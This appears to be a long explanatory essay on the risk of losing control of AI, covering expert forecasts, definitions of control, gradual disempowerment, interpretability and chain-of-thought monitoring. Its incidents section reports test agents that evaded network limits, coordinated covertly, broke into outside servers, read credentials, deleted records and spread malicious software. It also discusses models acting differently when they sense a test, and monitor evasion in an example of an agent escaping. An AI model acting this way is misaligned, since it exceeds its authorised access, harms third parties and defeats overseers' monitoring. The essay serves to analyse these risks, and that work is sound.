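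LEAP also asked for the same probabilities under two scenarios for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the risk by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. The relative difference is greater for the risk by 2030, which is 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress adds risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would come first and frighten governments into acting.

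The same people think smaller disasters are likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. In the earlier tournament, the superforecasters were far less worried about extinction than the experts were. Some people who expect serious accidents evidently think society will contain them.

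LEAP's definition of catastrophe differs from loss of control because it includes a plague that terrorists design with AI and excludes a takeover in which few people die. This explains some of the gap between its experts' estimates and Christiano's, but not all of it. If only one in five of his takeovers killed a tenth of humanity, his 50% estimate would still imply a 10% chance of such a disaster within three years. Even assuming rapid AI progress, LEAP's experts gave a 1% chance by 2030.

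A third group of experts gave higher probabilities, but its threshold for a catastrophe was much lower. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describes a study of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which people rate risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. According to *New paper*, a summary of the results, they judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe, while a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people. The summary also uses means, which a few high answers can raise.

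In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began putting such questions to AI models. The median forecast of four leading models for a catastrophe like LEAP's was 0.47% by 2030 and 12.3% by 2100, somewhat above the human experts' estimates. For the next twelve months, it was 0.01%. That July, one model had matched superforecasters on the institute's test of ordinary forecasting questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI now forecasts as well as the best people on traditional questions, but says researchers still need to learn how well this carries over to other kinds, such as what would happen if some other event came first. The models also learned from what people have written, including about AI risk, so they aren't a wholly independent check on human opinion.

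The table puts these results side by side.

| Who estimated it | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year from November 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | AI takeover if development continues as fast as possible | Three years from November 2026 | About 50% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% |
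| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 / by 2100 | 0.3% / 5% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | By 2030 / by 2100 | 0.47% / 12.3% |

### Multiplying steps

A single probability of an AI takeover gives readers no reasoning to examine. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the event into six steps, all of which must happen for the disaster to occur by 2070. He estimated the probability of each step, assuming all the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities. He considered AI that plans, understands its situation, and surpasses people at tasks that bring power, such as research and hacking.

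Bates, who comes from health economics, later asked 42 people interested in AI risk about a version of these steps. Of the 42, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* reports their average answers. Bates set no deadline, asked them to assume such AI would be invented, and added a step to separate AI that escapes control from AI that somebody deliberately misuses.

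| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Average in Bates's survey |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build such AI at a feasible cost | 65% | Assumed |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 97.2% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | Not included | 62.5% |
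| It meets situations in which it seeks power or can do great damage | 65% | 85.1% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 57.0% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87.2% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **18.7%** |

Carlsmith later raised his estimate from about 5% to about 10%. Bates could find no published account of which steps he had changed. He may have come to regard the first two steps as settled, since the probabilities of the other four multiply to 9.9%. If so, his estimate doubled because the technology seemed more certain to arrive, even though alignment looked no harder.

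Splitting an event into steps shows where people disagree. The difference between Carlsmith's 40% and the survey's 72.8% for the difficulty of building safe AI accounts for much of the gap between their totals. But the method can make a likely event look unlikely. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, and an author can nearly always find another step to add.

The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, which is hard to do in one's head. Suppose that AI systems have already begun to seek power and cause enormous damage. Then developers' tests have failed and governments have been slow to react, so a complete loss of control is more likely than it seems today. Someone who estimates the later probabilities from today's point of view will underestimate the risk.

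Carlsmith's steps also describe only one route to disaster, so multiplying their probabilities gives the chance of that route alone. In another, people might gradually hand over decisions to AI systems that never do anything dramatic, until they can no longer take the decisions back. If two independent routes each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening is nearly 10%.

### When the average misleads

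Bates thinks that even careful multiplication of probabilities hides something important when people are very unsure of them. Suppose a disaster needs two steps, and the probability of each is either 90% or 1%, depending on facts nobody yet knows. Suppose also that all four combinations are equally likely.

| First step | Second step | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
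| 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |

The average risk is 21%, but the risk is below 1% in three of the four cases and far above 21% in the fourth. Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, a single low value is enough to make the overall risk low. Bates applied this reasoning to the survey answers, using a method that works with the whole range of possible values for each step. The best estimate was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the averages, and the risk was more likely than not to be below 3%.

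The objection is that nobody can choose which row of the table applies to them. Anyone deciding today whether to accept this gamble faces a 21% chance of disaster, just as a player who draws a trick die from a box can have a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a six even though no die in the box has that chance. Expected harm depends on the mean, so the low typical figure doesn't make the gamble any safer.

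The two views apply to different decisions, the mean to whether to go ahead now and the spread to what to find out. Bates is right that researchers should put much more effort into learning whether the world is a high-risk or a low-risk one, for example by studying how hard alignment is. Bates doesn't treat 1.6% as negligible either, and remarks that anyone would think hard before donating bone marrow if the procedure carried that chance of death.

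The result also assumes that the steps are uncertain for separate reasons. If one unknown fact makes both steps likely or both unlikely, the two middle rows disappear. The risk is then equally likely to be 81% or 0.01%, and the average rises to 41%. Some facts about AI could plausibly link the steps in this way. For example, if models are good at hiding what they are doing, developers will find it harder to build safe ones, notice that they have failed, and recover afterwards.

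### Modelling the route to disaster

Nuclear engineers deal with linked failures by breaking an accident into smaller parts, and Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to do the same. They define risk modelling as both mapping the causal steps from a hazard to the harm and assigning a likelihood and a severity to each path. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and branches according to whether each safeguard works. A *fault tree* starts with the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

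As an example with invented numbers, suppose a research agent has a 1 in 10 chance of trying to copy itself to outside servers within a year. The company's monitor misses 1 attempt in 10, network controls fail to stop 1 in 10 of those, and in 1 in 10 of the remaining cases nobody can find all the copies. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 10,000. However, an agent that can fool the monitor is probably good at getting past network controls too. If those controls fail to stop half of the attempts the monitor misses, the risk rises fivefold, to 1 in 2,000. Touzet and colleagues recommend tools such as Bayesian networks, which record how the probability of each event depends on the others.

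Splitting the estimate into parts is more practical than asking people for one overall number, because developers can test some of the parts. For example, they can stage a thousand escape attempts and count how many the monitor misses. They can also see which improvement would help most, even if they don't trust the total.

The parts that nobody can test are a more serious problem for AI than for reactors. Reactor analysts have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, but no one has comparable records for estimating how often a future agent will try to escape. Unlike a pump, an agent may also look for a path that isn't on the tree. Touzet and colleagues found that published AI scenarios tend to concentrate on one area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually don't follow the whole chain from hazard to harm.

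Touzet and colleagues also compared five fields that manage severe risks, including nuclear power, aviation and submarine operations. All five use probabilities, but for outcomes that society considers unacceptable, they also require a guarantee that the system will stay safe in specified situations. AI developers can rarely give such a guarantee, because they can't inspect how a model works the way engineers inspect a reactor design. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that can be proven safe.

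### Whether the numbers mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these estimates. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability, much like the three that Knight described. A car insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, but AI catastrophe has no such *reference class*, because past animal extinctions and past inventions are too different from it. Astronomers can use physics to calculate the chance of an asteroid strike, but there is no tested theory of when AI escapes control. The third way is personal judgement, which would deserve some trust if the forecasters had a record of success on similar questions. They have no such record, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to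 events without precedent.

Events also do very little to correct these forecasts. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a takeover this year at 10% and another puts it at 0.01%, a thousandfold difference. If the year passes without a takeover, the first forecaster had given that result a 90% chance and the second 99.99%. An observer who trusted them equally at the start of the year should now give the second a weight of 53% and the first 47%.

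Much of this criticism is right. An estimate of 5% or 10% is not a measurement, and it would be a mistake to pass a law that takes effect when the median expert estimate crosses some threshold. But unreliable estimates can be too low as well as too high, so their unreliability is no reason to assume the risk is small. A government that ignores the estimates and lets companies train ever more powerful systems is still acting as though the risk were acceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that governments often act on good reasons without attaching a probability to them, and the reasons behind these forecasts do deserve more attention than the forecasts themselves.

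Comparisons between scenarios may also be more reliable than estimates of the risk itself. A bathroom scale that reads five kilos too heavy still shows whether someone has gained weight. Similarly, LEAP's experts may be badly wrong about the risk in both scenarios and still be right that it is several times greater in the rapid one, though they could all share a mistaken assumption about why speed matters. People choosing a policy that affects the speed of AI progress need the comparison more than either figure.

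Forecasters do have a record on one part of the problem, how fast AI improves, and most of them expected slower progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the general public did worst, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, on one measure, but it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but it passed $100 billion in July.

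AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Spread evenly over the years, that 60% comes to about 6% a year, so the event was unlikely on that forecast but not absurdly so. One such surprise would prove little, but several in the same direction suggest a bias in the forecasts.

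Todd is a LEAP panellist who had already argued that AI might advance quickly, so he had some stake in this verdict. But he also lists his own misses, including his forecast of a 7% chance of the mathematical result by the end of 2027. And he reports that most forecasters, though too cautious about what AI could do, were about right that it would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

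This record gives some reason to raise the estimates of catastrophe. If experts tend to underestimate the speed of progress, their 0.3% for 2030 probably gives too little weight to the rapid scenario, in which they put the risk at 1%. The size of the increase depends on how likely that scenario is, and LEAP's data on this are hard to interpret. In one question, LEAP asked panellists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the closest to reality. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that the answers may not be probabilities, since someone who answers 30% for the rapid scenario could be quite sure that 30% of the panel will choose it.

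Even if these experts were certain of rapid progress, their estimate of the risk by 2030 would rise only to 1%, far below Christiano's roughly 50%. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether people could keep control of AI systems that surpass them, which mathematics benchmarks and revenue figures don't test.

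## What it means for people to be in control

People who disagree about whether humanity could keep control of superhuman AI may also disagree about whether the thing to be controlled is a particular AI system, the level of a risk, or the course of AI development. People control a system if they can direct it, correct it and stop it. They control a risk if they can limit the chance and severity of harm to a level they accept. They control the course of development if they can decide which systems to build, how fast and for what purpose, and can change their minds later.

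People can lose any one of these and keep another. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, so it no longer controls the model, but the risk stays low if the model is too weak to do much damage. A more capable model might do exactly what each user asks, including the few who ask for help with a cyberattack. Every user then controls their own copy, but nobody controls the risk. Or five companies might all control their own models and have few accidents, yet no one decides where AI as a whole is going because none of them dares to slow down. A government with the power to halt all training could decide that, but halting training would not bring back an agent that had already copied itself to servers around the world.

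### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) say in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writing on loss of control never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The result must also depend on what the person does. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and a lottery winner does not control the draw.

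People can control a system in this sense without commanding every part of it, as a shepherd with a good dog controls the herd but not each sheep. Such control requires four things, which Chin and colleagues take largely from cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves through feedback. A hypothetical bicycle company can illustrate them. It has handed its purchasing to AI agents, which compare suppliers, negotiate prices and order parts.

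The company's managers must be able to set and change goals. They might decide to pay more for parts that last, or to stop buying from a supplier that mistreats its workers. They lose this ability if the agents draft the purchasing strategy and the managers merely sign it, or if the agents have agreed to ten-year contracts that nobody can get out of.

The company also needs a working *control loop*, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and checks whether the intervention worked. A manager completes the loop once by noticing that brake cables are arriving late, choosing another supplier and checking the next delivery. The loop breaks if the agents write the only reports the manager reads, or if nobody has the authority to cancel an order. It can also be too slow, since a monthly review won't catch in time a mistake that agents repeat every minute.

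A control loop that works on ordinary days may still fail on a bad one. A thermostat can measure the temperature perfectly and still not keep a house warm in a blizzard because the heater is too small. The system lacks what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called *requisite variety*, enough capacity to counteract whatever disturbances its surroundings produce. The bicycle company needs this capacity when a port closes or a supplier goes bankrupt. If it has dismissed all its purchasing staff, nobody left may know which other factory could make the part.

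Something similar happened at Klarna, a payments company. According to Chin and colleagues, an AI system did the work of 700 customer service agents and settled routine questions in under two minutes, compared with eleven for a person. But service in unusual cases became much worse. The chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to hire people again.

Finally, the goals of a system's parts must fit the goals of the whole. An agent told to cut the cost of each component may buy brakes that fail, and another told to keep stocks low may cancel the bulk orders that earned discounts. Chin and colleagues give an example from Starbucks in South Korea, where staff reportedly asked an AI tool for a phrase to rhyme with a slogan. The company used the catchy result to sell a tumbler called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Many people took this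 as mockery of the country's pro-democracy movement, customers boycotted the chain, and the chief executive lost their job. Seven people had reportedly taken part in a four-stage approval process, and some had signed off without opening the attachments, so the control loop had failed too.

Capacity and alignment often conflict, so tighter rules for its agents don't always give the bicycle company more control. A limit of $10,000 per order stops an agent from bankrupting the company, but it also stops the agent from buying a year's supply of tyres when the only factory that makes them is about to close.

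An off switch does not guarantee control either. Suppose a company's managers can shut down any of the AI agents that handle its purchasing, but the company would soon run out of parts without them. The managers' control over the system does not give them control over purchasing. A society that relied on AI to run its hospitals and power grids could be in the same position. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, judges have less control over their cases when their court receives large amounts of fake evidence generated by AI.

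The four conditions also apply to humanity as a whole, even though nobody is in charge of it. Scientists found that certain chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer began to recover. Chin and colleagues cite this as a control loop that worked for the whole species. They are less reassuring about capacity. Human institutions have usually failed at different times and for different reasons, which has kept any single failure from spreading everywhere. By late 2025, however, three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the market for the language models that businesses build into their own products, so a flaw in one model could now affect many institutions at once.

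Under this broad account, a person who misses a train has lost some control. Chin and colleagues accept this. They think nobody ever has absolute control and that small losses are a normal part of life. They care most about whether people can recover. They compare this to the mathematics of stability, in which some systems settle back after a disturbance while others drift further away. Klarna could hire people again, but a society that had forgotten how to run its power grid might not have time to relearn it.

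### Narrower definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a much stricter definition, under which loss of control occurs only if one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. The report calls this *active* loss of control and distinguishes it from *passive* loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer direct events.

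*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses "control" mainly to mean the tools for monitoring a deployed system and intervening. This usage covers much of the control loop but largely leaves out who sets the goals. The agenda also puts new emphasis on preparing society for misuse and failures, because attempts to prevent them have shown gaps. Such preparation is a way to keep a risk under control even when people can no longer control the system itself.

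The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has a definition between these and the broad one. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes it as a state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return it to an earlier safe state. An AI policy specialist interviewed for the paper complained that the term is "poorly defined to date". Even a chatbot that gets round one of its safeguards has technically escaped control. The institute grades warnings from 0 to 5 to reflect this range.

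Forecasters need an event that has clearly either happened or not, so narrow definitions are better for forecasting. The broad account is better for diagnosis because it shows how a loss of control begins while there is still time to reverse it. It seems sensible to keep the phrase "loss of control" for cases where people have no clear way to regain control, and to describe smaller failures by saying what people lost control of and for how long.

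### Dependence without a rebellion

Any definition of losing control that looks for a disobedient machine has trouble with cases where no machine disobeys. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe the best known of these in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

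If AI did most of the work, that dependence would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which can give less attention to their citizens because they don't need their taxes. A government that relied on taxing AI companies would be in a similar position. It might also have automated its police and army, in which case it would no longer depend on people who can refuse an order.

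The obvious remedies tend to move the problem elsewhere. A government could tax the AI companies and give everyone an income, but citizens would then depend for their livelihood on a government that no longer depended on them. The companies would also have the money and motive to lobby against limits on automation. People could therefore lose control of the course of events even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

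*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that before AI competes with people directly, people working with AI will compete with people working alone. If those working with AI win because they are faster, but mostly accept what it suggests, important work may stop reflecting human values while people still appear to be doing it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) finds this picture too passive. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies, he argues, interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. He draws on a historian's image of technology as an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through.

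He is right that the slide isn't inevitable. But people who resist need some leverage, and Kulveit and colleagues describe how they would lose it. A strike works because the employer needs the workers. If AI had already replaced them, they would have much less effect, however angry they were. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will object while their cooperation still matters. Neither side can yet settle this with evidence. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring it, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

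Suppose an AI system runs the economy and public services. Crime falls, incomes rise and most people are content, but nobody can stop the system or change its aims. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people might remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going. Elected officials might keep their formal authority. This counts as permanent disempowerment only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence.

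Chin and colleagues' definition fits this case well. These people are getting much of what they want, but they aren't in control, because they can't change the goals. We can test this by asking what would happen if they wanted something else. They are like a passenger on a train that happens to be going to the right town, who discovers they can't steer it only when they want to go somewhere else. Christiano would count this as a takeover even if it was pleasant.

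There are reasons to object to this even if citizens are content. People value having a say in their future, even when someone else could arrange it better. Apart from that, the risk may be low, but only for as long as the system's aims are right, and nobody could correct them if they weren't.

### Agents that left their tests

The *International AI Safety Report* took its examples of AI systems undermining human control from laboratory experiments. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

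*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account of a test it ran in July to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to see what they could do, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents working on those tasks found ways around both restrictions. They left messages for one another, shared what they had found, divided up the work, and searched for the answers on outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

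The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as login credentials. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. These actions did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the right answer but had read online that the test would also check how they got it, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

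*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts how Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems after two days and reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and linked them to the break-in the next. It then locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed some training.

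OpenAI lost control of these agents for at least eleven days, starting on 8 July, when they regained the internet access that a repair had cut off. The failure was mostly in its control loop. A team at the company had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related breakdown in early July didn't realise what was going on. They fixed the damage, and within days the agents had found new ways to communicate.

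OpenAI regained control, so the incident was not a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it. The company could also still decide what to train next. It is more doubtful that it had the risk under control. The harm was limited partly because another company had good defences, and partly because the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

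The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude had entered real systems. The company found a fourth in August. The agents' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open, so the agents reached these systems without breaking out of anything.

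| Model | What it did outside the test | What happened when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials from a real company, reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data, and deleted some records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise, and went on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security firm's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
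| An internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside organisations' systems | Had tried to abandon the task but had no way to do so |

The damage was modest, but hardly anyone had noticed it. The software repository's automatic defences removed the malicious software after about an hour. Otherwise, the runs simply ended, except where the research model stopped itself. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had detected nothing. Three of the incidents happened in April or later and the fourth in January, so for months Anthropic could not have intervened because it didn't know about them.

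Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. In September, after a longer investigation, it revised that view. When its researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model still carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model's decision to stop looked partly like luck, since it continued the attack in most re-runs. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

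It found no attempt to hide anything, no cooperation between agents, and no goals beyond the assigned task. In a recreation of the Mythos 5 case, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But a misconfigured connection can't explain everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took actions that nobody had authorised.

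Most public information about these incidents comes from the companies responsible, though the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the OpenAI case. On this evidence, each company temporarily lost control of particular agents, which caused harm while pursuing tasks the company had given them rather than by rebelling.

### Whether control is possible at all

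Better engineering could prevent many such incidents. Some computer scientists make the more radical claim that no amount of engineering could give people full control of an AI system much more capable than they are. The best known is Roman Yampolskiy, whose 99.9% estimate of the chance of doom is the highest published. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises the four types of control that he distinguishes, which he illustrates with a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop.

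Under *explicit* control, a self-driving car told to stop does so at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under *implicit* control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under *aligned* control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it takes the passenger wherever it thinks best without waiting for an order. The more freedom the car has to interpret its orders, the less harm a bad order can do, but the less control the passenger has. Yampolskiy concludes that no point on this scale gives people both complete safety and complete control.

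This trade-off is real, but it is less damaging than it looks. A passenger who wants to get home alive loses nothing when the car overrides a request to stop in the fast lane. The passenger's ability to choose the destination and change it on the way is what matters, and only delegated control takes that away.

The other argument comes from mathematics. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. If such a tester existed, someone could write a program that runs the tester on its own code and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

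In 2021, the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this result to the containment of superintelligence. Suppose that a checker *C* could always tell whether running a program would cause harm. Take any program *P* with any input *x*, and write a new program *Q* that does two things in order:

1. Run *P* on *x* in a sealed simulation, where it can do no harm.
2. If *P* finishes, do something harmful.

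*Q* causes harm exactly when *P* finishes on *x*, so by checking *Q* for harm, *C* would also determine whether *P* finishes on *x*. No program can do that for every program and input, so *C* can't exist.

The proof is sound, but it shows only that no single test works for all programs. A particular program may still be checkable. Anyone can verify, for example, that a program that adds two numbers and prints the result will finish. Engineers have proved much more demanding properties of the software in aircraft and railway signals, usually by writing it in a way that makes the proof manageable. The theorem also applies to payroll software, which companies still use successfully to pay their staff.

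A checker can also be useful without always giving a verdict. It could answer "safe" only when it has a proof and "don't know" otherwise. A regulator that licensed only the systems with a proof would reject some harmless ones but never approve a harmful one, and Turing's result doesn't rule this out. People can also limit what a program does without predicting it, for instance by cutting off its power after an hour. A very capable system might find a way around such limits, as OpenAI's agents did around theirs, but whether it could is an engineering question that can't be settled by a theorem about all possible programs. Control in Chin and colleagues' sense doesn't require certainty either, because it means achieving goals reliably.

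The argument does show that no universal scanner can certify every AI system a developer might build. Frontier models are also very different from the programs that engineers can prove things about. They can write and run new programs, they act on people and institutions that no one can describe completely, and there is no formal definition of "harm" that a checker could use. Strong assurance is therefore most likely for systems that developers have designed from the start to be checkable. If developers instead build whatever performs best and leave the checking until later, a suitable check may not exist.

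## How well developers understand their systems

The argument about control starts from the claim that developers don't understand their systems well enough to predict how those systems will behave. People can understand a system in several ways. Developers spend months training a model and then test it at length, but they understand it much better in some of these ways than in others.

### Four kinds of understanding

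Suppose an AI agent keeps a company's accounts. An auditor might want to know how the agent works inside, meaning what computation leads from an invoice to an entry in the books. They might also want to predict what it will do in an untested situation, such as when the chief executive orders it to backdate a sale. They might want to measure what it can do, including things nobody has asked of it, like getting into the bank's computers, and to know whether it would still keep honest books if nobody ever checked them.

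People can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. A dog's owner can predict what the dog will do when the doorbell rings without knowing anything about neurons. Meteorologists know the physics of the atmosphere well but can't forecast the weather two months ahead. An examiner can measure how good a student is at calculus without learning whether the student would cheat.

Training a model provides none of the four, because the procedure needs only a score. Suppose a network learns to add numbers of up to three digits. It might have stored the answers, or it might have learned to carry digits from one column to the next. Only carrying works on four-digit sums, but both methods get full marks on three-digit sums, so the marks don't show which one the network has learned. Similarly, an agent that always keeps honest accounts earns the same rewards in training as one that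 does so only when someone is checking, because someone is always checking during training. The scores also reveal little about abilities that no training task called for.

Pachocki compares the study of trained networks to neuroscience. Researchers find individual mechanisms, but nobody can fully describe what the whole system does. He describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company and become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. Because there is no satisfactory theory of generalization, he thinks being able to test alignment methods by experiment is arguably even more important than the methods themselves.

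Touzet and colleagues cite a contrast between web search engines and general-purpose AI models. The developers of a search engine can explain what each file of its code is for and investigate why it found a particular result, but developers of general-purpose AI models have very little ability to do either. What they know about their models is more like what biologists know about growing brains than what engineers know about aeroplanes.

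### Looking inside the network

*Interpretability* is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Developers can record every number in the network while it runs and change any of them, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean. A single unit often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many units that correspond to one concept.

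Researchers can test a pattern by changing it. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in a Claude model that was active when the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model began bringing the bridge into answers about other subjects. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the pattern affects what the model writes.

Anthropic now uses such tools when it audits its most capable models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong writer cheema (2026), describes how the company audited Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the record of each test, and a judge scored the record from 1 to 10 for signs of particular internal states. One of these states was treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a substantive choice. A score of 6 or more meant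 the readings connected the state to something specific the model did. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 for this state in 43% of the records, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

Researchers could not have got this result from the models' answers alone, since a model can react to signs of a test without mentioning them. But the result falls far short of explaining the model. The readings connect test awareness to a choice without showing what the model would have done without that awareness, and cheema complains that Anthropic published little or no estimate of this effect. Researchers also had to decide in advance which states to look for, so the audit could easily miss a harmful tendency that nobody had thought of. A judge then had to interpret the readings and could have made mistakes.

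Current tools can help researchers answer some narrow questions, such as whether a model is representing its situation as a test. Researchers can't use them to work out from the weights what an agent will do in a new situation, or to show that it has no harmful tendencies. Touzet and colleagues also describe interpretability's achievements so far as limited.

### Reading the chain of thought

A model's written reasoning is much easier to follow than its internal numbers. Pachocki says that monitoring this chain of thought has been OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work. The method depends on developers not rewarding or punishing the reasoning itself during training. If they reward only the outcome, a model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan in its reasoning. If they also punish reasoning that looks bad, they might teach the model to stop writing such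 plans down while still carrying them out.

OpenAI tried to protect the method from the start by hiding the chain of thought from users when it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Pachocki says the main purpose was to avoid pressure to supervise the reasoning, though OpenAI also wanted to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

Reading a model's reasoning can reveal that its output is misleading. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than the older Opus 4.6 to produce output that was misleading when compared with its chain of thought. Opus 4.7 did not appear to behave this way, so the problem doesn't simply grow with each release.

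According to Pachocki, however, OpenAI can rely on the chain of thought less and less. He gives three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of these messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free of supervision.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
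- Models can do much more without writing any reasoning at all.

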